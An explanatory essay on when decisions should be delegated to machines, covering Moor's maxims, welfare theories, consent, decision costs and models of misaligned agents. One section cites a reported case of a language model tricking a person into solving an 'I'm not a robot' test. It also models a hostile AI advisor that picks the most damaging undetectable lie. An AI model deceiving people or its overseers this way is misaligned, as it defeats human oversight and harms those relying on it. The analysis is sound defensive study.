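# When should a machine decide instead of a person? Welfare, consent and ways of life

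## What does it mean to let a machine decide?

The ethics of machine decision-making concerns which decisions people should hand over to computers. Philosophers took up the subject in the 1970s, when the machines they discussed played checkers and suggested antibiotics. It has since widened to include large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer or online with little supervision. Much of the vocabulary is older than this software and comes from the philosophical theory of what makes a life go well, from the ethics of consent, and from engineers who had to divide work between people and automatic equipment.

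### Ability and power

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) responded to some people's doubt that a machine can decide anything by distinguishing two senses of the word "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and choosing on that basis.

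Moor held that computers already decided in the broad sense, citing A. L. Samuel's checkers program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula based on features of the board. By playing many games, some against itself, it learned how much weight to give each feature, and it eventually beat a human champion. A critic might object that real deciding has to be conscious, but Moor pointed out that drivers in heavy traffic make many complicated decisions while thinking about something else. The critic could answer that those drivers are at least conscious beings. The dispute matters little for the practical question, because if a program refuses someone a loan, that person goes without the money whether or not the program was aware of anything.

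Another objection is that people use computers to make decisions, so the people are really the ones who decide. Moor thought this confused the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many Americans may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, because power requires the right position and its authority. Voters use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. In the same way, people can delegate to a computer by giving it the power to settle a matter. "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control," Moor wrote. He also warned of sham cases, such as a company announcing that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff when the computer has only worked out which fifth of the staff has the least seniority.

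Software designers now make a similar distinction. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how independently an agent operates, whatever its capabilities. Skill alone therefore does not give a machine the power to decide. Developers may require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

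It is less clear what else people hand over along with the power. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as more than splitting a task into parts, because it also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The framework covers delegation to people as well as to machines, and a person can certainly take on responsibility. Moor denied that a computer can. He argued that it may cause a bad result, but "one cannot sue a computer", so the people who delegate to it have a continuing duty to ask how competent it is and why they are using it. If he is right, an organisation that treats its software as having taken on the responsibility has left nobody to answer for the outcome.

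### Four grades of handing over

Moor's other main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. It took laboratory results and allergies as input, listed the likely organisms, recommended a therapy and explained its reasoning on request. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Physicians still prescribed the treatment. Suppose a hospital gave such a program more power, one step at a time.

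| Grade | What the program does | What happens if the physician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports the likely bacteria and the drugs that work against them | The patient gets no drug |
| Recommends | Names one drug and a dose | The patient gets no drug |
| Decides subject to override | Sends an order to the pharmacy, which the physician can cancel or change | The patient gets the program's drug |
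| Decides without override | Sends an order that nobody on the ward can stop | The patient gets the program's drug |

Delegation begins when the program can send the order itself. The program may be no more capable than when it only recommended drugs, but the patient now gets the drug it selects unless someone intervenes. Override is a person's power to set the machine's decision aside, before or after it takes effect. Overriding a decision afterwards helps only if someone can undo the effect. A physician who learns of an order once the drug is in the patient's vein can do little to reverse it. Tomašev and colleagues count reversibility among the features that should govern how people delegate, since a drafted email is harmless, but a sent email or a deleted database may do harm that is hard to undo.

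Lists like this one come from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators control underwater vehicles from a distance, and their report gave the field a ten-level scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that designers must ask which functions to automate as well as how far. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and the degree of automation can differ for each. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this approach through the standard levels of driving automation and the work of Feng and colleagues, who define five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026),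 other recent scales are based on how well the agent performs or on the agent's own role.

Engineers also speak of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Roughly, a person in the loop must act, one on the loop may step in, and one out of the loop has no part. Ivanov (2023), in *Automated decision-making*, concluded that humans can be left out of the loop for quick, frequent, standardised decisions in which an error does little damage, but that decisions with serious ethical issues call for human participation. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it assumes a view about which harms matter.

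In practice a machine can have more power than its official grade suggests. Feng and colleagues describe two versions of an agent that writes a research report. One asks the user what she wants from the report. The more independent version picks a format and asks her to confirm it. She makes the final decision both times, but in the second case she starts from the agent's choice. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. There is some evidence for this effect in ordinary writing. Research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that AI suggestions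 can influence what people write, and the opinions they express, even when those people keep final approval. Experiments are needed to find out how often people merely endorse what the machine has chosen.

### When consulting becomes delegating

Someone who asks a chatbot a question gives it no formal power and remains free to ignore the information or recommendation it provides. Yet people can treat the answer as final. For that case, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) proposes that AI delegation occurs when a person adopts a machine's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation, any one of which is enough.

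If a woman asks a language model what might be causing her knee pain and takes the list to her doctor, she has consulted the model. If she asks whether she needs a doctor, is told no, and stays at home without looking further, she has delegated the decision. Because the definition includes "framing", it also covers less obvious cases. A man who asks whether to leave his job may get a reply that treats the choice as one between money and free time. If he never thinks about his colleagues after that, the model has shaped his decision without recommending anything.

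Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest ways to detect the shift. Researchers could test whether people adopt a recommendation that conflicts with their own earlier view, with expert advice, or with an alternative the experimenter offers. They could also measure whether people search less, spend less time on the options, seek fewer second opinions, or become less willing to justify the choice in their own words. These tests need a baseline, because a person who would otherwise have tossed a coin deliberates more when she asks a chatbot. The definition also fits much ordinary trust in doctors and lawyers if a professional takes the machine's place, so meeting it cannot by itself be a fault. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are concerned that professionals answer for their advice and can be challenged on it, which may not be true of a language model.

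They concede that nobody yet knows how common this kind of delegation is. Most studies record what people intend, would be willing to do, or report having done, and few observe them relying on AI in a decision that matters. Still, the definition captures something the four grades miss. The hospital delegates through an act that happens on a particular date, while the woman with the knee delegates through her behavior, perhaps without noticing, and can stop at any time by checking the next answer.

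### Whose life the decision concerns

Some decisions mainly concern the person who delegates them. Moor's smallest example was which shoe to put on first in the morning, and he thought a computer that decided this for people would be a meaningless intrusion. Other decisions concern someone other than the person or firm that delegates them. Ride-hailing and delivery firms, for example, use software to assign tasks to workers and set their performance targets. Tomašev and colleagues point to a growing literature that links such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. Some decisions concern a whole community. When a town lets a program time its traffic lights, no resident can keep the old timing.

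Many cases fall on both sides of these divisions. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores using an AI agent as a patient's proxy in advance care planning, where people set out the medical treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A patient who appoints such a proxy makes a decision about her own life. But by the time the proxy has to choose, she cannot correct it, and the situation looks much more like a machine deciding for another person.

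### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* stresses the words "good for". A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving it is good for the donor is an open question. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into the three kinds that Derek Parfit set out in 1984, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* challenges the division. If a program could plan the free time of a man who wants to learn the piano but finds practising tedious, these theories can disagree about which evening would be best for him.

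On the hedonist account, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so the program should cancel the piano and schedule comedies. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users whatever experiences they most valued, such as writing a great novel, without any of it really happening. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,642 philosophers who answered in a 2020 survey, 13% would enter the machine and 77% would not. This is weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks, because the survey asked whether they would enter, and a parent might refuse for her children's sake while believing that the machine would be pleasant and good for her.

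Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when he gets what he wants. On this view, the program should keep the man at the keyboard. Economists adopted the view partly because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. But satisfying a desire does not always seem to make someone's life better. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure and creates a powerful craving for itself every morning. An addict could satisfy that craving daily for decades and be no better off. Defenders reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by asking what a person would want if fully informed. A program that only tracks what its user clicks on does not distinguish these desires from any others.

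Objective list theories say that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. A program following such a theory might schedule piano practice for the man even if he objected, because he would acquire a skill, or it might send him to see his sister. Critics call this élitist. A milder, hybrid view holds that the goods on the list benefit only those who also enjoy or want them. Some philosophers put autonomy on the list as well. On their view, a program that planned the man's evenings perfectly might still leave him worse off in one respect, because he wouldn't be planning them himself. So the claim that a machine decides better is incomplete unless the person making it says which account of welfare they mean.

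### Consent, autonomy and ways of life

Consent is permission, and it changes what others may do. A traveller who tells a friend to book whichever train he likes has consented to his choice, even if she turns out to dislike the train. Her consent does not make the choice good for her, but it means she can't complain that he booked the train without her permission.

A person is autonomous when they govern their own life by their own judgement and values. Someone who turns down a better-paid job because she has thought about it and would rather stay near the sea acts autonomously, even if the other job would have made her happier. Engineers use the word differently. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user. A machine can have a lot of autonomy in this sense while its user has less control over her own life,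 and she may have consented to the arrangement.

A way of life is a lasting pattern of activities, skills, relationships and values that people share and live by. In a town where most households cook in the evening, for example, people know how to shop for a meal, children learn recipes from their grandparents, and families talk at the table. A program that planned and ordered every meal might improve everybody's diet, but it might also leave a generation that cannot cook and seldom eats together. Parasuraman and colleagues observed long before language models that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it.

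Any criterion for delegation must address three questions about a program like that one. Who would be better off, and on which account of welfare? Who has agreed, and do they include the households that would rather go on cooking? What must stay with people, even if the program would choose better? Moor's own rule depends heavily on the first question, since it goes by results and keeps only our basic goals and values out of the computer's hands.

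## Should a machine decide whenever the results would be better?

The welfare criterion is the rule that a machine should decide whenever people would be better off if it did, counting all effects. Many arguments for automation rest on some version of it. The usual justification for letting software control a city's traffic lights is that drivers will get home sooner and breathe cleaner air.

"All effects" includes more than the quality of the decision. A program that picks better mortgages than its users would pick also saves them an evening of reading, but some of them lose the satisfaction of arranging their own affairs, and in ten years they may all know less about mortgages. Effects on other people count too. An app that sends one driver down a quiet street saves him five minutes, but if it sends every driver there, the residents have to live with heavy traffic. The criterion also needs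 an alternative to compare the machine with, and often the best one is a person who asks the machine for advice and then makes up her own mind.

The case for this criterion is that if people would be better off with a machine deciding, counting everything that affects how their lives go, then anyone who keeps the decision with a person is letting lives go worse than they could. Anyone who does that owes a reason to the people who end up worse off.

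### Moor's three maxims

Moor arrived at a rule of this kind by rejecting three others, which he called "dubious maxims". He thought each seemed plausible at first but failed in some cases.

One maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. Moor agreed that people enjoy making many of their own decisions. But suppose a computer could diagnose and prescribe so much better than people that it saved many lives and prevented a lot of suffering. He thought this would be a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide, even if people wanted to do it themselves. His example doesn't specify whether these people are physicians or patients. A physician's enjoyment of prescribing weighs little against her patients' lives, but the case is harder when a patient wants to choose his own treatment, because he bears the risk.

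Another maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples were factory work and long space flights, which can be so boring, slow or dangerous that it would be better to use a computer even if it decided somewhat worse. A program that inspects parts on a conveyor belt might miss a few more faults than a person would, but nobody would have to stare at the belt for eight hours a day. The faults also affect the customers who get the parts, so whether the program should decide depends on what the parts are for.

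The last maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Moor imagined that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths and injuries than people did, and that accidents soared whenever passengers took over. He saw a persuasive moral and prudential argument for not letting passengers take over in that case. If passengers instead mostly caught the computer's mistakes, the same reasoning would support giving them the controls.

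In place of the maxims, Moor proposed treating computer decision-making as an instrument. In each situation, people should find out whether using a computer would serve their goals and values better than using a person. They should also keep asking how competent the computer is and what evidence shows it, though Moor worried that economic incentives would stop them. For example, an insurer that saves a lot of money by automating its claims department has little reason to examine the refusals closely. He also thought society could make the opposite mistake of leaving people with decisions that computers ought to make.

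Moor's rule is broader than the welfare criterion. The basic goals that he did not want computers to set include happiness and less suffering, but also the search for truth and understanding, which people might value even if it made nobody's life better. The rule is also vaguer, because Moor wrote of "our" goals as if everyone shared them. A landlord and a tenant, for example, may want very different things from a program that screens applicants for flats.

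The counterexamples show only that the maxims have exceptions. A hospital could still start by assuming that physicians may override its software, and drop that assumption only on strong evidence that their overrides harm patients. Moor's case-by-case method also requires someone to investigate each situation, and sometimes a wrong answer would do too little harm to justify the effort.

### The cost of deciding

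Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's *Second-Order Decisions* (1998; published in *Ethics*, 1999) made this burden central to its account of how people decide. They observed that people who expect hard or repeated decisions often choose a strategy in advance so they don't have to work through each one. Choosing the strategy is a second-order decision.

One strategy is to adopt a rule, such as never borrowing money. Another is to adopt a presumption, which holds until there is good reason to set it aside. Moor's maxims could therefore work as presumptions even if they fail as rules. People can also follow a routine, take a small reversible step, flip a coin, or delegate the decision to someone else.

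Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit held that rational people try to minimise the sum of decision costs and error costs. Decision costs include the time, money, boredom and anxiety involved in reaching a decision, and the regret people expect to feel afterwards. Error costs depend on the number, size and kind of mistakes people make. If there were no decision costs, it would usually be best to work out every case separately. Since there are, a strategy that leads to more mistakes can still be better overall. A commuter who always takes the same road will sometimes sit in a traffic jam, but she doesn't have to study a map every morning. In Moor's factory example, the program likewise makes more errors but spares a person the tedium.

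When people delegate to each other, they mostly shift the burden of deciding from one person to another. A husband stops worrying about the family's investments because his wife now does the worrying. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit pointed out that this can be unfair, for example when one parent leaves a child's alcohol problem entirely to the other. If software has no welfare of its own, delegating to it can remove much of the burden without shifting it to anyone else. This is an advantage over delegating to a person, although a parent who left the drinking problem to a chatbot would still be abdicating responsibility.

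Delegating to a machine also has drawbacks. Someone has to set the program up, tell it what they want and check what it has done. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit noted that a delegate may adopt second-order strategies too, so a program told to find good insurance might simply pick the lowest premium. They also noted that deciding whether to delegate, and to whom, may take enough effort to count against delegating at all.

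### A rule for delegating

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit offered no formula, but their two costs can go into one if we add the value of choosing, which is what a person gains from making a choice, apart from how good the chosen option is. On the welfare criterion, a person should delegate if

(human error loss − machine error loss) + (human cost of deciding − machine cost of deciding) − value of choosing > 0.

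The error loss is how much worse the chosen option is, on average, than the best one available. The machine's cost of deciding includes any fee and the time people spend supervising it.

Suppose a woman renews her health insurance every year. To put everything on one scale, count a burden as $60 if she would pay $60 to avoid it. The plans she picks leave her $300 a year worse off, on average, than the best plan for her, while a program's picks would leave her $180 worse off. Choosing costs her $60 in time and tedium. With the program, she would spend $20 on a small fee and a quick check. Before counting the value of choosing, she gains

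(300 − 180) + (60 − 20) = 160.

If making the choice herself is worth $50 to her, the total is +110 and she should delegate. If it is worth $200, the total is −40 and she should keep the decision. The program still picks better plans with less effort in the second case, so under the welfare criterion the most competent party should not always decide.

The cost of setting up the arrangement can also change the answer. Suppose she values choosing at $50 but has to spend a weekend comparing programs, which costs her $150. If she uses the program once, she ends up $40 worse off. If she uses it for five years, she gains $550 before subtracting the $150, and ends up $400 better off. Other things being equal, it therefore makes more sense to delegate decisions that recur every year than decisions people make once.

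Many people dislike choosing. Sunstein (2024) wrote in *Second-Order Agency* that making one's own choices can be an extraordinary benefit or an immense burden, and that people may reasonably hand the burden to a doctor or an algorithm. It is cleaner to put everything unpleasant about choosing into the cost of deciding and leave only the gains in the value of choosing. If someone dreads insurance forms, the $60 already includes her dread, so giving her a negative value of choosing as well would count it twice and bias the sum towards the machine.

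Sunstein added that an institution that makes people choose when they would rather delegate is being paternalistic. The welfare criterion does not rule this out, since people can be wrong about whether they would be better off delegating. An employer that requires its staff to choose their own pensions might benefit them if they learn something useful from choosing.

A later version of *Second-Order Decisions*, published as a book chapter in 2023, warns against treating the sum of costs as a straightforward cost-benefit calculation, because guilt, boredom and lost money differ in kind and no simple scale covers them all. It adds that people sometimes want responsibility for a decision, such as what to do next year, even if someone else would make it better. The dollar figures are therefore most useful for finding out how precise an estimate the question needs. The woman with the insurance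 should delegate if making the choice herself is worth less than $160 to her. If she is sure it's worth less than $100, she doesn't need a more precise estimate. If she thinks it might be worth anything between $100 and $250, the formula can't settle whether she should delegate.

Letting a machine decide whenever the results would be better also leaves open how to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Suppose a program that schedules hospital appointments saves 900 patients an hour each but adds two hours for each of another 100, for a total saving of 700 hours. Someone who cares only about the total will approve, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst off will want to know who the 100 are. If they are mostly patients who live far from the hospital and have no car, the saving looks less attractive.

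### What counts as an error

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit defined errors as outcomes that fall short of the best, "whatever the criteria for deciding optimality". Their approach therefore works with any account of welfare, but nobody can estimate the error losses without choosing one. Measuring the losses in money isn't enough. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something valuable only as a means to something else.

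Suppose the insurance program picks the plan with the lowest expected total cost, and this plan has a high deductible (the amount a patient must pay before the insurer pays anything). If the woman chose for herself, she would pay more for a plan with no deductible.

On a hedonist account, her welfare depends on how the year feels to her. The program's cheaper plan would make her worry about the bill every time one of her children ran a fever, so it might be worse for her than her own choice. Suppose the losses are now $150 for her choice and $260 for the program's, and that she takes no pleasure in choosing.

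On a desire account, her welfare depends on what she wants. Suppose she wants above all to save for a house, would put up with the worry, and has a mild wish to run her own affairs, worth $50. The original losses of $300 and $180 then still apply.

Suppose that, on an objective list account that includes autonomy, running her own affairs is worth $200 whether or not she cares about it. The losses are again $300 and $180.

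| Account of welfare | Her error loss | Program's error loss | Saving in cost of deciding | Value of choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 150 | 260 | 40 | 0 | −70 (keep) |
| Desire | 300 | 180 | 40 | 50 | +110 (delegate) |
| Objective list with autonomy | 300 | 180 | 40 | 200 | −40 (keep) |

The figures are invented, and another hedonist might fill in the first row differently. The hedonist and the objective list theorist agree here for unrelated reasons, and better software could make them disagree. If the program asked how much a deductible would worry the woman and chose a plan accordingly, the hedonist might tell her to delegate. The objective list theorist might not, because she still wouldn't be making the choice herself.

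Sunstein (2026) argued in *Liberal AI* that AI-powered "Choice Engines" could make people much better off while preserving their autonomy, by supplying missing information and countering the biases that lead people to harm their future selves. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replied by describing a woman who can always opt out but no longer has the developed judgement that would make opting out meaningful. She may be doing well by every measure that Sunstein tracks. A hedonist would object only if she felt worse, but someone who counts autonomy as part of welfare will think she has lost something important. The example doesn't show how often people lose their judgement in this way, which is an empirical question.

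The Cosmos Institute also objected that the algorithm now sets the standards for what counts as doing well, instead of the woman. This makes error losses hard to measure. If years with a program have taught its users to want whatever it picks, they will report few errors in a satisfaction survey however badly it chooses, so the survey cannot show that delegation made them better off.

Someone who defends the welfare criterion can answer almost any objection by counting another effect. If people resent the program or lose skills because of it, that counts against it. This is fair as long as these things really affect how well people's lives go. But a woman who insists on choosing her own insurance because it is her business may not be claiming that she is better off for it. If the defender counts her insistence as worth $200 anyway, and would give any other objection whatever value it took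 to offset the machine's benefits, then the criterion can never favor a machine that someone objects to, and it has become a consent criterion.

### When the machine may have other aims

Suppose the maker of the program in the insurance example may be taking commissions from insurers. If it is, the program steers the woman towards their plans, and she loses $500 a year instead of $180. If the chance of this is p, her expected loss from using the program is 180 + 320p. If she values choosing for herself at $50, delegating gains her 110 − 320p, which is positive if p is below about 34%. Even if she thinks there is a one in four chance that the maker takes commissions, she should expect to gain $30 by using the program.

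Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study this problem in a general form. They point out that people often delegate to others whose aims differ from their own. Investors pay advisers whose fees they would rather avoid, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. The advisers and doctors know enough to make up for it. Herrmann and colleagues set out three things that a person should weigh:

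- Accuracy is how good the agent's beliefs about the world are.
- Alignment is how closely its aims match those of the person who delegates.
- Reach is the range of options and problems open to it, which may be wider than the person's own.

In their model, the person and the agent both have definite beliefs and aims, and each picks the option with the highest expected value given its own beliefs and aims. They admit this is rarely true in practice, particularly of AI systems based on neural networks, and offer their results as a benchmark.

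### Delegating everything and delegating one thing

Herrmann and colleagues first consider an agent that shares the person's aims and differs only in what it believes. Suppose Alice has to bet on which of two claims is true. She wins 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, and she thinks the claims are equally likely, so she expects 0 if she bets herself. The agent gives the first claim a probability of 80% when it is true, and the second a probability of 90% when that one is true. It therefore always bets on the true claim, so Alice expects to win 1 by letting it bet for her.

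It takes much more for Alice to want the agent to make every possible decision. Herrmann and colleagues use an earlier result by Kevin Dorst and others, which shows that she should want this exactly when she totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that, for any quantity and any threshold, if Alice learned that the agent expected the quantity to be at least that high, she would expect the same. In symbols, with Alice's expectation written E_A and the agent's E_M, the condition is

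E_A[X | E_M(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

If Alice learns that the agent expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, she must expect at least 10 millimetres too. She must defer in the same way about share prices, her health and everything else she might have to act on, which is more trust than most people place in any single adviser.

The condition is even stricter when the agent may have different aims. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice should hand over every decision only if, after learning exactly what the agent believed and wanted, she would have no strict preference between options that the agent didn't share. The proof needs some technical conditions, most importantly that options can be freely combined.

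The main idea of the proof is to construct a decision that Alice should not delegate. Suppose the agent might be in a state of mind in which it would pick B, while Alice, if she knew about that state of mind, would want A. Alice then faces a choice between two options that are identical unless the agent is in that state of mind, in which case one gives A and the other gives B. She expects to do worse by delegating this decision than by taking the option that gives A herself. One such decision is enough to show that she should not delegate everything. For example, an agent that shares all her aims but cares slightly too little about her privacy might serve her well for years, but in some possible decisions that difference would lead it to pick an option she would not want.

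Alice can tolerate much more disagreement if she delegates only one kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues describe a bet on rain that costs her x if it stays dry and pays 1 − x if it rains. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, but she believes it is badly underconfident, and that rain is certain if it says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. Whatever x is, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide whether to bet. When x is between 0.4 and 0.6 she does better, because the agent then bets only if it is going to rain.

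If x is 0.9, the agent turns the bet down even when its forecast is 60%, although Alice would accept if she knew the forecast. So she disagrees with the agent about some bets but should still prefer its decision to one she makes unaided. She would do better still if she could hear the forecast and decide for herself, because she would know that 60% meant certain rain. So even if a machine decides better than an unaided person, it doesn't follow that the machine should decide. It may be better for the person to ask the machine for information, provided she can interpret the answer without too much effort.

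### The box

Herrmann and colleagues also give an example of how better information can fail to make up for different aims. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she opens it she gets that amount, and if she leaves it shut she gets nothing. On her own, she expects (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 from opening it, so she always does.

The agent can first look inside a different box, which rules out one of the possible amounts in Alice's. If it finds 8, for example, Alice's box must contain −5 or 3. These average −1, so an agent with Alice's aims leaves her box shut.

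The agent's aims may also be distorted. It gets either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does from opening the box, with equal probability. The distortion has to apply only to opening, because adding the same amount to both options would not change what the agent does. The table gives Alice's payoff for each of the six equally likely combinations of what is in the box and what the agent has ruled out.

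| In the box | Agent rules out | Alice decides | Agent with her aims | Agent with +4 for opening | Agent with −3 for opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

An agent with Alice's aims earns her 2.33, so she should delegate to it. One that is too keen to open the box opens it every time, whatever it knows, and earns her 2.00, the same as she would get by deciding alone. One that is too reluctant to open it earns her less than 2.00. If she knows the agent's aims are distorted but not in which direction, she expects 1.92 from delegating, so she should decide for herself.

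Alice may not know whether the agent's aims are distorted. Suppose the probability that the agent shares her aims is q. Delegating then earns her 2.33q + 1.92(1 − q), which is more than 2.00 as long as q is above 20%. So Alice should delegate unless she is more than 80% sure that the agent's aims are distorted. The threshold is low because the distortions are mild. If a distorted agent could leave her 50 worse off, she would need to be much surer that it shares her aims.

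Herrmann and colleagues compare the options with a net score instead of these averages. The score is the expected loss from mistakes minus the expected gain from opening boxes with positive amounts, so lower is better. Mistakes include opening a box with a negative amount and leaving a positive one shut. The score gives the right answer for the distorted agent but the wrong one for the agent with Alice's aims. That agent scores −1.83 and Alice scores −2.00, so by this measure she should decide alone, although she would earn less that way.

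The score is flawed because it counts missed gains twice. When the agent doesn't open a box containing 3, the score adds 3 to the agent's losses and also leaves it out of the agent's gains. When Alice opens a box containing −5, the 5 counts only once. The paper's appendix also treats avoided losses as gains, which corrects the ranking.

Using expected payoff avoids the problem, and so does using expected loss alone. Someone who always knew what was in the box would average (3 + 8)/3 = 3.67. The expected losses are 1.67 for Alice, 1.33 for the agent with her aims and 1.75 for the distorted agent. Subtracting each from 3.67 gives the expected payoffs of 2.00, 2.33 and 1.92. The two methods must agree whenever everyone faces the same boxes.

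They can differ when the agent has options that the person lacks. In another of the paper's examples, Alice is equally likely to face any of three boxes with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut, so she expects 0.67. The agent has the same beliefs and aims, but might also face two boxes that she cannot get at, with averages of 2.5 and 5. It expects 1.90. Expected payoff is the right comparison here because the best possible result is no longer the same for both. Alice would still do better by delegating if the agent charged her a fee of 1 each time, although she would rather not pay it.

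Herrmann and colleagues go further, arguing that Alice should delegate even to an agent that is trying to harm her if its worst option is better for her than her own best option. But the range of things an agent can do can also be a reason not to delegate. A program that can borrow money in its user's name can lose him more money than one that can only recommend shares, even if both have the same beliefs and aims.

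### Limiting what the machine can affect

The distorted agent in the box example is careless of Alice's interests but not hostile to them. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may want the opposite of what its user wants. They cite reports of language models misbehaving, including one model that tricked a person into solving an "I'm not a robot" test for it. In their model, a designer chooses which facts about patients to give an AI. The AI formally only advises, but the designer treats patients according to its report as long as the report fits the existing data.

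Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of its patients. It gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly, loses 1 for each it treats wrongly, and gets 0 for each it leaves alone. Without more information, it should treat nobody. The hospital then tells the AI which patients have a characteristic that 40% of them share, such as a blood marker. At best, these are exactly the patients the treatment would help. An honest AI reports this, and the hospital gains an average of 0.40 per patient.

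A hostile AI could report that nobody with the marker needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits what the hospital already knows. The hospital then treats the 60% without the marker, none of whom need it, and loses 0.60 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, the hospital should use the AI only if it thought the AI had less than a 40% chance of being hostile.

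The hospital has a third option, which is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose that only 25% of patients need treatment and that the AI knows only about a characteristic that 1% of patients have. To get the other 99% treated, a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which the hospital knows is false. It can therefore cause the wrong treatment of at most 1% of patients, but the same limit means that an honest AI can do little good.

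This protection is weaker when the hospital's own data don't clearly favor either treating or not treating. If half of all patients need treatment, a hostile AI can claim that none of the 1% need it and that slightly more than half of the 99% do. That claim is consistent with the data and is enough to get nearly everyone treated.

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hostile AI knows the truth and chooses the most damaging lie that will go undetected. Few real systems are likely to be that bad, and people can learn about milder faults from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating delegation as a series of trials in which a person sometimes decides for herself, sometimes lets the agent decide, and shifts towards whichever has done better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method settled on the right choice across a range of set-ups, but they add that this works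 less well as the stakes rise. The woman with the insurance can try the program for a year or two and compare the bills, but a patient can decide only once whether to have a dangerous operation, so any evidence about who would decide better has to come from other people's cases.

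## How can we tell who decides better, and what has been found?

The best evidence about who decides better comes from assigning cases at random to a person or a machine and following the people affected long enough to see how they do. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except in who decided. More often, researchers have only records of past human decisions and work out what a program would have decided in the same cases. This is cheaper, but it can make either the people or the program look better than they are.

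### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues collected 758,027 of these decisions from 2008 to 2013 for *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges had released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a program to use a defendant's age, current charge and past record to predict whether the defendant would miss court, and tested it on cases not used in training.

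It is hard to compare a judge's decisions with a program's because nobody knows whether a defendant the judge jailed would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Suppose judges release 70 defendants out of 100. A program would also release 70, but it would jail ten of the people the judges released and release ten of those they jailed. If six of the ten it would jail missed court, the program did better only if fewer than six of the ten it would release in their place would have done so. We can't tell from the records how many would have, and the judges may have jailed those ten for a good reason that isn't in the file, such as their behavior in court.

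Kleinberg and colleagues solved part of the problem by using two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and defendants are assigned to them more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 miss court. A stricter judge with a similar 100 releases 80, and 15 miss court, so jailing ten more people prevented three missed dates. The researchers then have the program choose ten people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. If seven of those ten missed court, the program would release 80 people, as the stricter judge did, but with 11 missed dates instead of 15.

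The program beat the stricter judges in comparisons like this one. But the method can only test jailing more people than lenient judges do. To estimate what would happen if the program also released people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, the program reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. One reason is that judges released about half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

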